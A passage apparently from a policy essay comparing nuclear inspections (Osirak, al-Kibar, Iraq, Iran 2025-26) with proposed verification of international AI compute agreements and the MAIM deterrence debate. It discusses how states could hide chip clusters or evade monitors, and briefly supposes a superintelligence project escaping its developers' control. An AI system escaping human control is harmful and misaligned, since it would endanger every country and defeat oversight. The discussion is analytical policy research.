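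Lake is probably right about the last months before the Iraq war, when no inspectors' report by March 2003 would have changed many minds in Washington. Coe and Vaynman better explain how Washington reached its view, since its suspicion grew out of years of Iraqi refusals. Neither account suggests that less monitoring would have kept the peace. The invading army was heading for Baghdad and did not need inspectors' information to find its target, and suspicion had grown during the four years without inspectors.

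### Osirak, the Syrian reactor and the Soviet bomb

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 while the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. Israel did not need the inspectors to locate it, because France was building it in the open and Iranian aircraft had already attacked it in September 1980. Israel could also follow the construction schedule without the IAEA's help.

Inspectors had not reported any diversion of nuclear material at Iraq's Osirak reactor before Israel bombed it in 1981. Israel did not much dispute this, but it expected Iraq to misuse the reactor later. Safeguards could not rule that out, so accurate monitoring did not solve the commitment problem. Iraq then moved its effort into a secret enrichment program, which neither the IAEA nor American planners fully detected before 1991.

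No inspectors were monitoring Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, which Syria had not declared. Israeli intelligence identified it in 2007 with the help of photographs from inside the building. American analysts agreed that it was a reactor but had not found the other plants that a weapons program would need. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he preferred to expose the site and demand that Syria dismantle it, and that Prime Minister Ehud Olmert refused. Israel bombed the reactor that September. Publicity and inspectors would have warned Syria and made a later strike harder, so Israel preferred to keep inspectors out. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

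The Soviet program is the best example of secrecy protecting an investing state. American leaders knew it existed, but with no inspectors in the country, no satellites and few agents, they had no usable list of its plants. Their war plans aimed atomic bombs mainly at cities. As late as the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, but the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

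A good list of the plants would have lowered c, but c would still have been enormous, because the Red Army could have answered a strike on them by invading Western Europe. The lack of such a list made a preventive attack less attractive, but it is hard to believe that this was the main reason there wasn't one.

### What inspectors had reported about Iran

Iran accepted unusually intrusive monitoring under its 2015 nuclear agreement. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and in 2021 Iran stopped carrying out the extra monitoring. By May 2025, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Its regular inspectors could still weigh the uranium. Fortune (2025), which saw a copy of the confidential report, reported that they found 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60%, almost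 50% more than in February. By the agency's measure, about 42 kilograms of such uranium is enough for one bomb if Iran enriches it further, so the stock would have been enough for nine.

The inspectors had thus detected an alarming stockpile and could say how fast it was growing, but not whether Iran intended to make a weapon or how long that would take. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, reminded its board that the agency had also found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations (IAEA 2025). The agency's May 31 report linked undeclared activities at some of the sites under investigation to work Iran had done before 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. The association judged that there was still time to negotiate, though not much. American intelligence agencies thought that Iran was not building a weapon.

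On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said on the first day of the war that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and originally planned to attack in April, so the board's resolution cannot have caused the decision. It may well have made the attack easier to justify, and Al Jazeera's *Why Iran conflict has raised new questions about IAEA's credibility* suggests that the agency may have raised tensions.

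### The charge that inspection data helped the attackers

Shortly before the war, Iranian media published documents that they said came from a haul of Israeli secrets. Ynet's *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reports that Iranian sources accused the IAEA of passing confidential Iranian communications to Israel. According to Fair Observer, the charge was that Grossi, the agency's director, had given Israeli intelligence the locations of research sites and the names of scientists. The Jerusalem Post found the published documents unconvincing, partly because some were public records of Grossi's visits. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that Grossi, for his part, said there was "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and studied confidential agency documents.

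The best-documented incident was smaller and began with an inspection on May 14, 2025 at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. Two inspectors took some pages of the plant's design information to Vienna instead of leaving them at the site. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA acknowledges that the pages partly described the plant's interior. It calls the removal an oversight, says it returned the pages on May 26, and denies that they contained anything that compromised the plant's security. Iran barred both inspectors. American bombers struck Fordow less than four weeks after the pages were returned.

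Nobody has published evidence that the pages or any other inspection data reached the attackers, and the attackers had good sources of their own. Western intelligence agencies discovered Fordow before the IAEA visited it. After the strikes, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said a small team of American analysts had studied the plant since 2009, including its geology, construction and ventilation shafts. Israeli agents had stolen a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Israel also killed nuclear scientists in their homes in June 2025, which required knowing their addresses and habits, details that inspectors would have had little reason to record.

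Inspections may still have helped the attackers. Seven of the facilities they hit had held nuclear material under IAEA monitoring, and the agency's reports had for years described what Iran was doing at each. An attacker could have used those reports to check its own intelligence or to decide which halls mattered most. But Israel and the United States would almost certainly have attacked even with a slightly worse picture of Fordow. The evidence for Iran so far consists of an accusation and a plausible way for inspection findings to reach the attackers, whereas for Iraq in 1998 it includes testimony from officers who knew how planners had built the target list.

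### Access after the attacks

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran enacted a law on July 2, 2025 suspending cooperation. By September the inspectors had returned only to the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Iran offered to consider visits to other undamaged sites case by case. For the bombed sites, it would write its own report before negotiating. The IAEA replied that Iran could not suspend its obligations, though the agency was willing to discuss changing its methods to take Iran's security concerns into account. Inspectors at a bombed site would learn what had survived, which an attacker planning a second strike would most want to know.

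Detection has suffered severely. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but it had not verified Iran's stock for nearly a year when Arab News published *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites*, which put the stock at about 440 kilograms before the American strikes. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant a day before the June 2025 war, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026). In November, The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

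Keeping inspectors out did not protect Iran from another attack. Israel and the United States struck again on February 28, 2026, when no inspector had visited the bombed sites for more than eight months. They cited the nuclear program as a justification, according to Fine Day Radio, which also reported that Grossi said in the first days of the war that he had no indication of damage to nuclear installations. Later attacks did hit some, Hürriyet Daily News reported in November in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

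Refusing access had not kept Iran safe. It may have prolonged the suspicion, since the attackers could no longer cite any independent account of where the uranium was. But the war was about more than nuclear material, and the attackers had learned the year before that Iran's air defenses could not stop them, which had lowered their estimate of c regardless of what inspectors saw. Secrecy may also have saved particular sites or stocks, but nobody outside Iran can check this.

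The two sides have since argued about whether Iran agreed to let inspectors back. In June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio insisted that it had, and warned that Trump would have "some decisions to make" if it did not comply, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November. In its defense, Iran cites its security and an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear program, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). If the offer is as described, the worry about what inspectors might pass on is plausible.

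### Records of attacks and the problem of selection

The table compares these cases. Its last column is a judgment about what would have happened with less inspection, and the evidence is thinnest for Iran.

| Case | What inspectors supplied | What the attacker had from other sources | Would less inspection have prevented an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union before 1949, not attacked | Nothing | Knowledge of the program, few locations | No attack to prevent |
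| Osirak, 1981 | Reports of no diversion | Location and construction schedule | No |
| Iraq, 1998 | Targeting knowledge, mostly of the regime | Palaces and bases known from 1991 | Unlikely, but the list would have been poorer |
| Iraq, 2003 | Evidence against a nuclear program | Enough to invade | No |
| Syria, 2007 | Nothing | Photographs and location | No |
| Iran, June 2025 | Size and growth of the uranium stock | Long study of the sites, agents in Iran | Very unlikely |
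| Iran, 2026 | Almost nothing new | Experience of the 2025 strikes | No |

Inspectors clearly supplied targeting knowledge for one of the six attacks, and the attacker used it mostly against targets other than the weapons. In two of the other five, no inspector had recently seen the sites that worried the attacker most. This is some evidence against the strongest fear about inspections, but six attacks on three countries are too few to calculate a rate.

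Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear program or seriously considered doing so, and analyzed them statistically. They found that attacks were more likely when the two states had fought violently before, when the state with the program was highly autocratic, and when the two had divergent foreign policy interests. None of these factors concerns what inspectors reveal. All three would also make a state more likely to attract inspectors and to resist them, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of inspection in such data.

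Suppose there are 100 nuclear programs, and rivals suspect 20 of them of having a military purpose. Inspectors visit 16 of those 20 but only 24 of the other 80. Rivals then attack a quarter of the suspected programs, inspected or not, and none of the others. Four of the 40 inspected programs are attacked (10%), compared with one of the 60 uninspected programs (less than 2%). Inspected programs are attacked about six times as often, although inspection has no effect on the attacks in this example.

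Selection can also make inspection look safer than it is. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the states that inspection would weaken most refuse it, so the inspected programs are mainly those where a leak would do little harm. An inspector's report on a program that its owner had good reason to hide might be much more dangerous than any in the historical record.

Lists of attacks also leave out the inspected programs that were never attacked. More than 180 states have safeguards agreements with the IAEA, and hardly any have had their nuclear plants attacked. Argentina and Brazil, which once suspected each other of seeking nuclear weapons, have inspected each other's facilities through a joint agency since 1991, and as far as anyone knows, neither has used what it learned to plan a strike. But the two had begun to reconcile years before the first joint inspection, so the inspections may be more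 a result of their peaceful relations than a cause.

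## What monitoring of compute reveals

A nuclear inspector can weigh a country's enriched uranium and work out how many bombs it would make. Counting AI chips is much less informative, because a chip looks the same whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a military system. Monitors therefore have to find the chips and then learn how they are being used. Satellite images are good for finding chips but reveal almost nothing about their use. Monitors mostly need equipment or people inside the data center to determine that.

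### Declared and undeclared uses

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that organizations with large clusters of AI chips confidentially report what they own and how they use it. A verifier would then check that the declared work took place as described and obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared clusters. If all of this holds, the state cannot have broken the agreement with large-scale compute, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Smaller projects fall outside their scheme.

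A state that wants to cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of discovery. Suppose a verifier would find an undeclared cluster 95% of the time but would notice a forbidden training run at a declared site only 60% of the time. The detection rate that matters for deterrence, p, is then about 0.6, and better satellites would not raise it. Baker and colleagues point out that using only the lowest rate ignores small violations along several routes, which could add up to a large one.

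Searching for undeclared clusters reveals their locations, while checking declared work reveals how far a training run has progressed. A rival could use the locations to choose targets and the progress to decide when to act. An agreement could therefore reveal one kind of information and protect the other, depending on which checks it includes.

The table compares the main sources of information.

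| Source | Existence and location | Timing | Purpose | Reliability | What else it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Good for large sites in a known area | Good for construction, poor afterward | Almost nothing | Good for buildings, rough for capacity | Layout, power and cooling equipment |
| Power supply | Good where the data are trustworthy | Start of operation, perhaps of training runs | Some signs of training | Promising at home, doubtful in a rival's country | Activity of other users of the grid |
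| Chip sales and inventories | Totals and owners, few addresses | Deliveries, a few months before use | Nothing | Good for totals, weaker for China | Suppliers; in a full inventory, every address |
| Announcements and permits | Good in the United States, patchy elsewhere | Planned dates, often optimistic | Sometimes the customer | Mixed | Blueprints and backup power |
| Records of chip use | Declared sites only | Progress of training runs | Good if complete | Low without independent checks | Models, data and methods |
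| Cryptographic reports from hardware | Declared chips only | Potentially exact | Potentially the best | Unproven against a capable state | Little if the design holds, a great deal if it fails |
| Inspection | Confirms declared sites | State of the work | Limited without records | Good for counting | Interiors, staff and routines |

### Satellite images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) compares images of two sites with what companies and utilities had announced. One is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before confirms this. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken on April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was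 still going up in August. Khazna first promised to start operating the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

The company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but a rival that relied on its press releases would have expected the site to be running more than a year too soon. Companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate their progress. A rival state that believes them will think it has less time than it does, so satellite images could make it more patient in cases like this one.

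The other site is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. Analysts saw a new substation about as large as a neighboring one with a planned capacity of 150 megawatts, and inferred that it had the same capacity. The local utility's plans for another 150 megawatts matched this estimate. An estimate based on cooling equipment was much less precise, at 200 to 500 megawatts; the published figure was 300 megawatts.

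Colossus also provides a small example of verification, in which outsiders found more equipment than was permitted and obtained a correction. The company had permission for 15 gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered plane in spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, it began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Aerial photographs can show how many turbines a site has because turbines stand outdoors, but they can't show how many chips are inside.

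The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that satellite images don't show what chips a building contains or what the chips are doing. The images are better for following construction than for watching a finished site, where the only visible change may be the number of parked cars. Clouds can block the view, and recent high-resolution images are expensive. Even a very large data center can be hard to find if the analyst doesn't know where to look, because it may resemble other industrial sites.

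Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts estimate computing power from an image. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the analysts count the cooling units and fans outside the building and calculate how much heat these could remove, which tells them the power of the equipment inside. They then estimate the number of chips from what the owner has been buying. Analysts can easily make mistakes. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

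Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. A site that appears to hold 100,000 chips could easily hold 71,000 or 140,000, even if the analysts are right about the type of chip. Satellite images might therefore expose a state that had built three times its allowance, but not one that had exceeded it by a quarter. Other evidence narrows the range. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates from different sources, which ran from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

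Analysts recognize an AI data center by its cooling equipment, backup generators and substation. Because the data center depends on this equipment, an image good enough to identify the site also shows some of what an attacker could target. Images taken before the roof goes on can show where the rows of computers will stand. Anyone who can pay for the images can get this information, with or without a verification agreement.

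### Power and chip supplies

A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which is hard for a utility to overlook. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether the United States could find much smaller undeclared clusters on its own grid. The basic method is to look for customers whose average power use is high and close to their peak, because AI chips run around the clock while most businesses close at night. Monitors can also compare the electricity entering part of the grid with the amount that meters downstream record. Utilities already use this comparison to detect theft. In British Columbia, where illegal cannabis growers were stealing power at thousands of sites, the utility cut annual theft by over 80%.

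Parshall judges the search "tractable if not perfect" and finds that in many scenarios it would take about as many physical inspections as American workplace safety officials already carry out, roughly 30,000 a year. But this assumes that the monitor can trust the measurements. A foreign government would have to rely on its rival's meters or install its own, and the readings would also cover factories and military bases. The method is therefore more promising for a government enforcing an agreement on its own companies than for one checking another government.

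Power readings can also help indicate what a facility is being used for. Parshall cites research showing that training models and serving customers produce different patterns of power use at a facility's meter. A monitor that could tell them apart would also see when each training run started and stopped.

Chip production is much easier to follow than electricity because few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. Finding chips that have already been sold is harder. Analysts using public data traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to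 the companies that owned them, but linked only 15% of the total to specific buildings.

That share has since risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that began in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Epoch AI estimates that by December 3, 2026, it covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The uncertainty comes partly from the world total, which is itself an estimate. Epoch AI's *Data centers* counts 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's peak demand.

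An agreed inventory would replace these estimates with a count. It would greatly help verifiers search for undeclared clusters, because they could subtract the declared chips from the number factories had shipped to see how many were missing. But an inventory with the address of every chip would also give an attacker a nearly complete list of targets.

### Records, hardware reports and inspectors

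To learn what chips are doing, a verifier has to look inside the data center. Baker and colleagues describe a check in which the developer declares its models, training data and code, and the verifier repeats a sample of the work on a separate cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, the declared run probably took place. Sensors attached to the chips measure how heavily the chips have been used. If the declared runs account for only 70% of that use, the developer has to explain the other 30%.

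The chips could also log their own work. A security feature called secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, which could keep the log and sign it with a secret key that the owner can't read or change. Another feature, Confidential Computing, would let the verifier test a model without seeing it, because the model and the test stay encrypted outside the chip and only a result such as "pass" or "fail" comes out. The UK AI Security Institute has used an early version in a pilot project with the AI developer Anthropic.

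In principle, reports of this kind would be the best evidence of purpose and would disclose the least, but it is unclear whether designers can make them safe enough for rivals to use. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technology until research has made substantial progress. The verifier also has to trust chips that its rival may have designed or altered. A failure would be serious for the inspected state too, since the declarations contain its most valuable secrets.

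People are a simpler source, because whistleblower programs and staff interviews need no new technology and intelligence agencies already do some of this work. Suppose whistleblowers would expose a violation 50% of the time, interviews 30% and spies 40%. If these sources failed independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 79%. But all three depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are, so their failures are probably linked and the real chance would be lower, perhaps much lower.

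Inspectors can count chips, check seals and confirm that a building is what its owner declared, but they can't tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one by looking at the machines. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore combine inspectors with cameras, power measurements and repeated workloads. If doubts remain, the owner would switch the hardware off, and the verifier would check that it stayed off.

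This last resort has a security advantage because a verifier can confirm that a chip is off without learning anything about the owner's models or progress. A complete pause would therefore leak less timing knowledge than an agreement that allowed commercial training and banned military training, but it would cost the industry far more.

### What a rival would learn about the United States and China

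Most large American data centers are easy to locate. Builders must apply for permits, and Epoch AI has found addresses, blueprints and the number of planned buildings in the applications. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) describes a commercial database that uses similar public records to track 5,000 data centers around the world. Observers usually have plenty of time to notice a site during construction. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) puts the time from the start of construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years.

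A formal declaration would give China little new information about where to strike these sites, but it could reveal more about which ones matter. Epoch AI often cannot find out who rents the computing power in a building, or how much they rent, because the contracts are secret. An inspector might learn that one hall in Texas was training America's most advanced model, which would distinguish it from dozens of similar halls. Declarations might also cover government clusters that appear in no commercial database.

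A strike on a few American sites might accomplish little. Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), argues that the American AI industry is already difficult to attack effectively because of its size and diversity. This would change if the government gathered much of the country's best hardware for a single project.

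China would reveal more by declaring its sites. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, only three of the 86 sites Epoch AI was tracking were Chinese. That 3.5% share reflects the limits of public sources, since China has at least a tenth of the world's AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise mention 1.12 million chips that analysts could attribute to China but not to any company. American intelligence agencies presumably know much more than the public does, so declarations would add less to their knowledge than these figures suggest.

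Outsiders can still study a Chinese site once they know about it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger data center, which has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If China's advanced computing depends on fewer chips, each site it reveals may be harder to replace. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that equal inspection rights would be much riskier for China than for the United States.

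The number of newly revealed sites is a poor measure of the added danger. If a rival already knows 18 of a country's 20 largest clusters, a declaration reveals only two more, but they may be the two the owner had the strongest reason to hide. Each country would probably learn little that helps it target the other's ordinary commercial sites, and more that helps it target military and undisclosed ones.

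Baker and colleagues accept that an adversary could use declared locations to choose targets, but they are fairly relaxed about this risk. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that deterrence and physical protection could reduce the risk. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because both superpowers had submarines that would have survived an attack on the declared bases, whereas a country might have no backup for its largest training cluster.

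### Compute as a sign of a coming power shift

Even a perfect count of chips would be an uncertain guide to future power, partly because algorithms improve. Parshall uses an estimate that algorithms currently become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 next year and 11,000 the year after. If an agreement also slowed research so that efficiency grew by only 50% a year, the same run would still need only about 44,000 chips after two years. A cap on chips that keeps a dangerous capability out of reach when states sign it could therefore permit that capability a few years later, even if every state complies.

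Developers can also improve a model after its initial training, using much less compute. A draft treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten examine would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, but would limit further training of an existing model to 10²³. A monitor that watched only for very large runs could miss a sizable gain in capability. It would also miss a change in use, because a government can use a company's commercial model for military work without building anything.

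Baker and colleagues conclude that verification is unlikely to keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They suggest using it to watch the frontier instead, so that governments understand the newest systems and have time to prepare defenses before others can build those systems. In terms of the proliferation models, compute monitoring could then warn of the next large shift in power but would be poor at preventing slow gains from older hardware.

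### Why AI may be in the "dead zone"

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI has the two properties that make arms control hardest. Outsiders can barely distinguish military from civilian uses, and AI is becoming part of almost everything that armies and companies do. Because the uses look alike, verifiers have to inspect more closely, and because AI is so widespread, closer inspection reveals more information unrelated to the agreement.

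Technologies with only one of these properties have been easier to control. Warships use the same shipyards and much of the same technology as merchant ships, but guns and armor make them easy to recognize, which is another reason the interwar naval treaties needed no inspectors. Nuclear plants can make fuel for either reactors or bombs, so controlling them requires intrusive inspections. Governments accepted these inspections because a visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Space technology acquired both properties in the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and satellites had become important to a wide range of military and commercial work. American and Soviet negotiators repeatedly tried and failed to ban anti-satellite weapons.

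Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and they reject proposals for an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA. To check how a government uses an AI model, inspectors would probably need its algorithms and training data, which could expose weapons and trade secrets. Retraining a civilian system for a military task might also take hours rather than months. Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial breakthroughs to remain fairly public, but warn that this openness could provide cover for military work and so make rivals more suspicious.

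Their argument is strongest for agreements about what AI systems do. It is weaker for limits on the hardware used to train the most advanced systems, because large training clusters are physical objects and fairly rare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, though the number must have grown since. Large clusters take a year or more to build and depend on chips from a handful of factories. They are also becoming more conspicuous. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

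A ceiling on the size of training clusters would resemble the old limits on warship tonnage, because a verifier would not need to know what the hardware was for. But it would apply to every company that wanted a larger cluster, including those with no military customers. To exempt commercial projects, states would have to distinguish them from military ones, and Vaynman and Volpe's objection would apply again. So AI as a whole is probably not beyond arms control, but industry would most resist the agreements that are easiest to verify.

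### How close detection could come to the threshold

In the simplest nuclear example, peace required a detection rate of at least 75%, and a lasting shift in power raised the requirement to roughly 90% or more. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that nuclear safeguards aim for a similar standard, about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material.

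Nobody has measured p for AI, but slow construction gives monitors more chances to find a site. Suppose that each three-month review of satellite images, permits and chip deliveries has a 30% chance of exposing a very large new site. The chance of discovery is then 83% over five reviews and more than 99% over fourteen, which is about the longest construction time that GlobeSt reports. This calculation assumes that missing the site in one review doesn't make missing it in the next more likely, so it overstates the chance of discovery if the owner is hiding the site. Still, for new construction on the scale of Colossus or Abilene, a detection rate above 0.9 seems realistic even without an agreement.

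Existing clusters are harder to detect because there is no construction left to see. Koopmanschap and Barten think large sites are mostly detectable when nobody tries to conceal them. They can't rule out substantial clusters that are deliberately hidden, though hiding the largest would be difficult. An accurate inventory of chips would help more than additional satellites, but only if the verifier could trust the starting count.

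Monitoring is weakest at detecting forbidden work at a known site. A monitor outside the site would have to infer the work from power use, recruitment, leaks and espionage, and would often suspect innocent companies. For this violation, p is probably well below 0.75 today. Adding inspectors, protected whistleblowers and power records might bring it close to 0.75. Reaching 0.9 would probably require hardware reports and sensors that engineers have yet to build or test against a capable opponent.

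The necessary detection rate also depends on what a cheater stands to win and lose. Parshall uses a rule from inspection theory, under which cheating is worthwhile as long as the detection rate p is below gain/(gain + penalty). If the penalty is as large as the gain, a rate of 0.5 is enough to deter. If a government thinks the gain from advanced AI is nine times the worst possible penalty, the rate has to be 0.9. This rule counts a penalty that the simple nuclear model leaves out, so an agreement with severe and believable sanctions could work with weaker monitoring. Deterring governments that expect AI to be decisive would require the strongest monitoring.

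A complete pause would be easier to check than any rule about how chips are used. The verifier would only have to confirm that the chips at declared sites were off, and could probably do so more than 90% of the time with seals, power meters and regular visits. The overall detection rate would then depend mainly on how many chips were missing from the inventory.

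## Whether visible and vulnerable AI projects deter each other

A state can threaten a rival's data centers without an agreement or inspectors. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such threats could keep the peace. Under their proposed regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), governments would restrain their AI projects because they expect rivals to sabotage them otherwise. Coe and Vaynman see exposure to attack as a reason for states to refuse inspection, but Hendrycks and his coauthors want AI projects to stay exposed, because a project that nobody could stop would alarm rivals more.

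### The case for MAIM

The argument for deterrence starts with superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could field new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even neutralize their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, every other country would be in danger too. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, and American promises of good behavior would not reassure Russia.

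Hendrycks and Khoja expect the bid for dominance to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They believe rivals could notice this in time, because most projections allow months to years between a recursion and superintelligence. Rivals could also stop it, because the hardware costs billions of dollars, gives off too much heat to hide easily underground and depends on fragile supply chains, and security at most AI companies is lax. Rivals would be willing to act, since intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on foreign technology and prepare to disrupt it when much less is at stake. A government that foresees this should decide that a recursion isn't worth attempting.

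Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to make the threat more orderly. They recommend that governments agree on an escalation ladder, running from covert interference to open attack, so that a rival has several chances to back down. Governments would discuss which developments would provoke sabotage, and would adopt transparency measures to distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services. Companies would build data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid defenses so strong that they looked like preparation for a breakout.

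Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the deterrence argument into three claims about the United States and China. He estimates a chance of about 70% that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives about 60% to China delaying American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if that happens, about 60% to the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. The whole chain therefore has a probability of roughly 25%. He also separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. Someone who thinks sabotage is likely could still want to prevent it.

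### Whether a lead would bring dominance

Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind the United States in AI in 2025 and could probably have stolen an American model. If the gap stays that small, neither country dominates the other and there is little reason for sabotage. Delaney adds that a state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable its arsenal might still leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) treats Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as an example of hype about military AI's effect on strategic stability.

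Defenders of MAIM answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. Theft might close the gap, but a defender commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay counted theft as a kind of sabotage, since it also removes the leader's advantage.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organization RAND, expects many small steps that advance some fields much faster than others, rather than a sudden leap. Many advantages would take years to matter because discoveries still have to be tested and products manufactured. He concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. For now, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much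 as having the best model.

If Mazarr is right, MAIM is mostly unnecessary, because neither government will be frightened enough to strike. But his forecast depends on how fast AI research speeds up, and Rendall and colleagues think a self-reinforcing cycle may already have begun, because AI coding agents now do so much engineering. A government could reasonably hope for gradual progress without relying on it for its security.

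### Seeing the decisive step

The premise that rivals would notice a recursion in time is probably the weakest. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) sets out the objection most fully. Intelligence agencies can follow chips and data centers, but progress also comes from new algorithms and model designs and from better use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that cost much less than comparable American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, although American intelligence had been following Chinese AI for years.

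A state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or might miss a new model design that mattered much more than the chips. A state also has reason to spread false information that understates its progress. Close spying is hard to tell from stealing secrets to catch up, so a state that spies for reassurance may provoke its rival.

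Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but deterrence still fails if the rival can't see what it is supposed to punish. Their answer on timing is better. A recursion that took a year would give spies many chances to learn of it, and thousands of AI systems doing research would need a lot of hardware. But much of that hardware could already be running in a known data center, and forbidden work there is the hardest violation to detect.

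Inspections could show whether a rival has crossed a red line, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting frontier AI, calls this circular. A state that can't tell whether its rival has crossed a red line can't credibly threaten to respond, so it can't use that threat to obtain inspections. It could threaten something else the rival values, but this would amount to blackmail, and a rival forced to admit inspectors would have strong reason to mislead them.

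Hendrycks and Khoja expect a more gradual process, in which spying supports a crude deterrent and both sides then prefer inspections to guesswork. The history of satellites and missile limits makes this plausible. But the process requires the crude deterrent to work well enough from the start, and it might not work well enough against a recursion.

### Where to draw a red line

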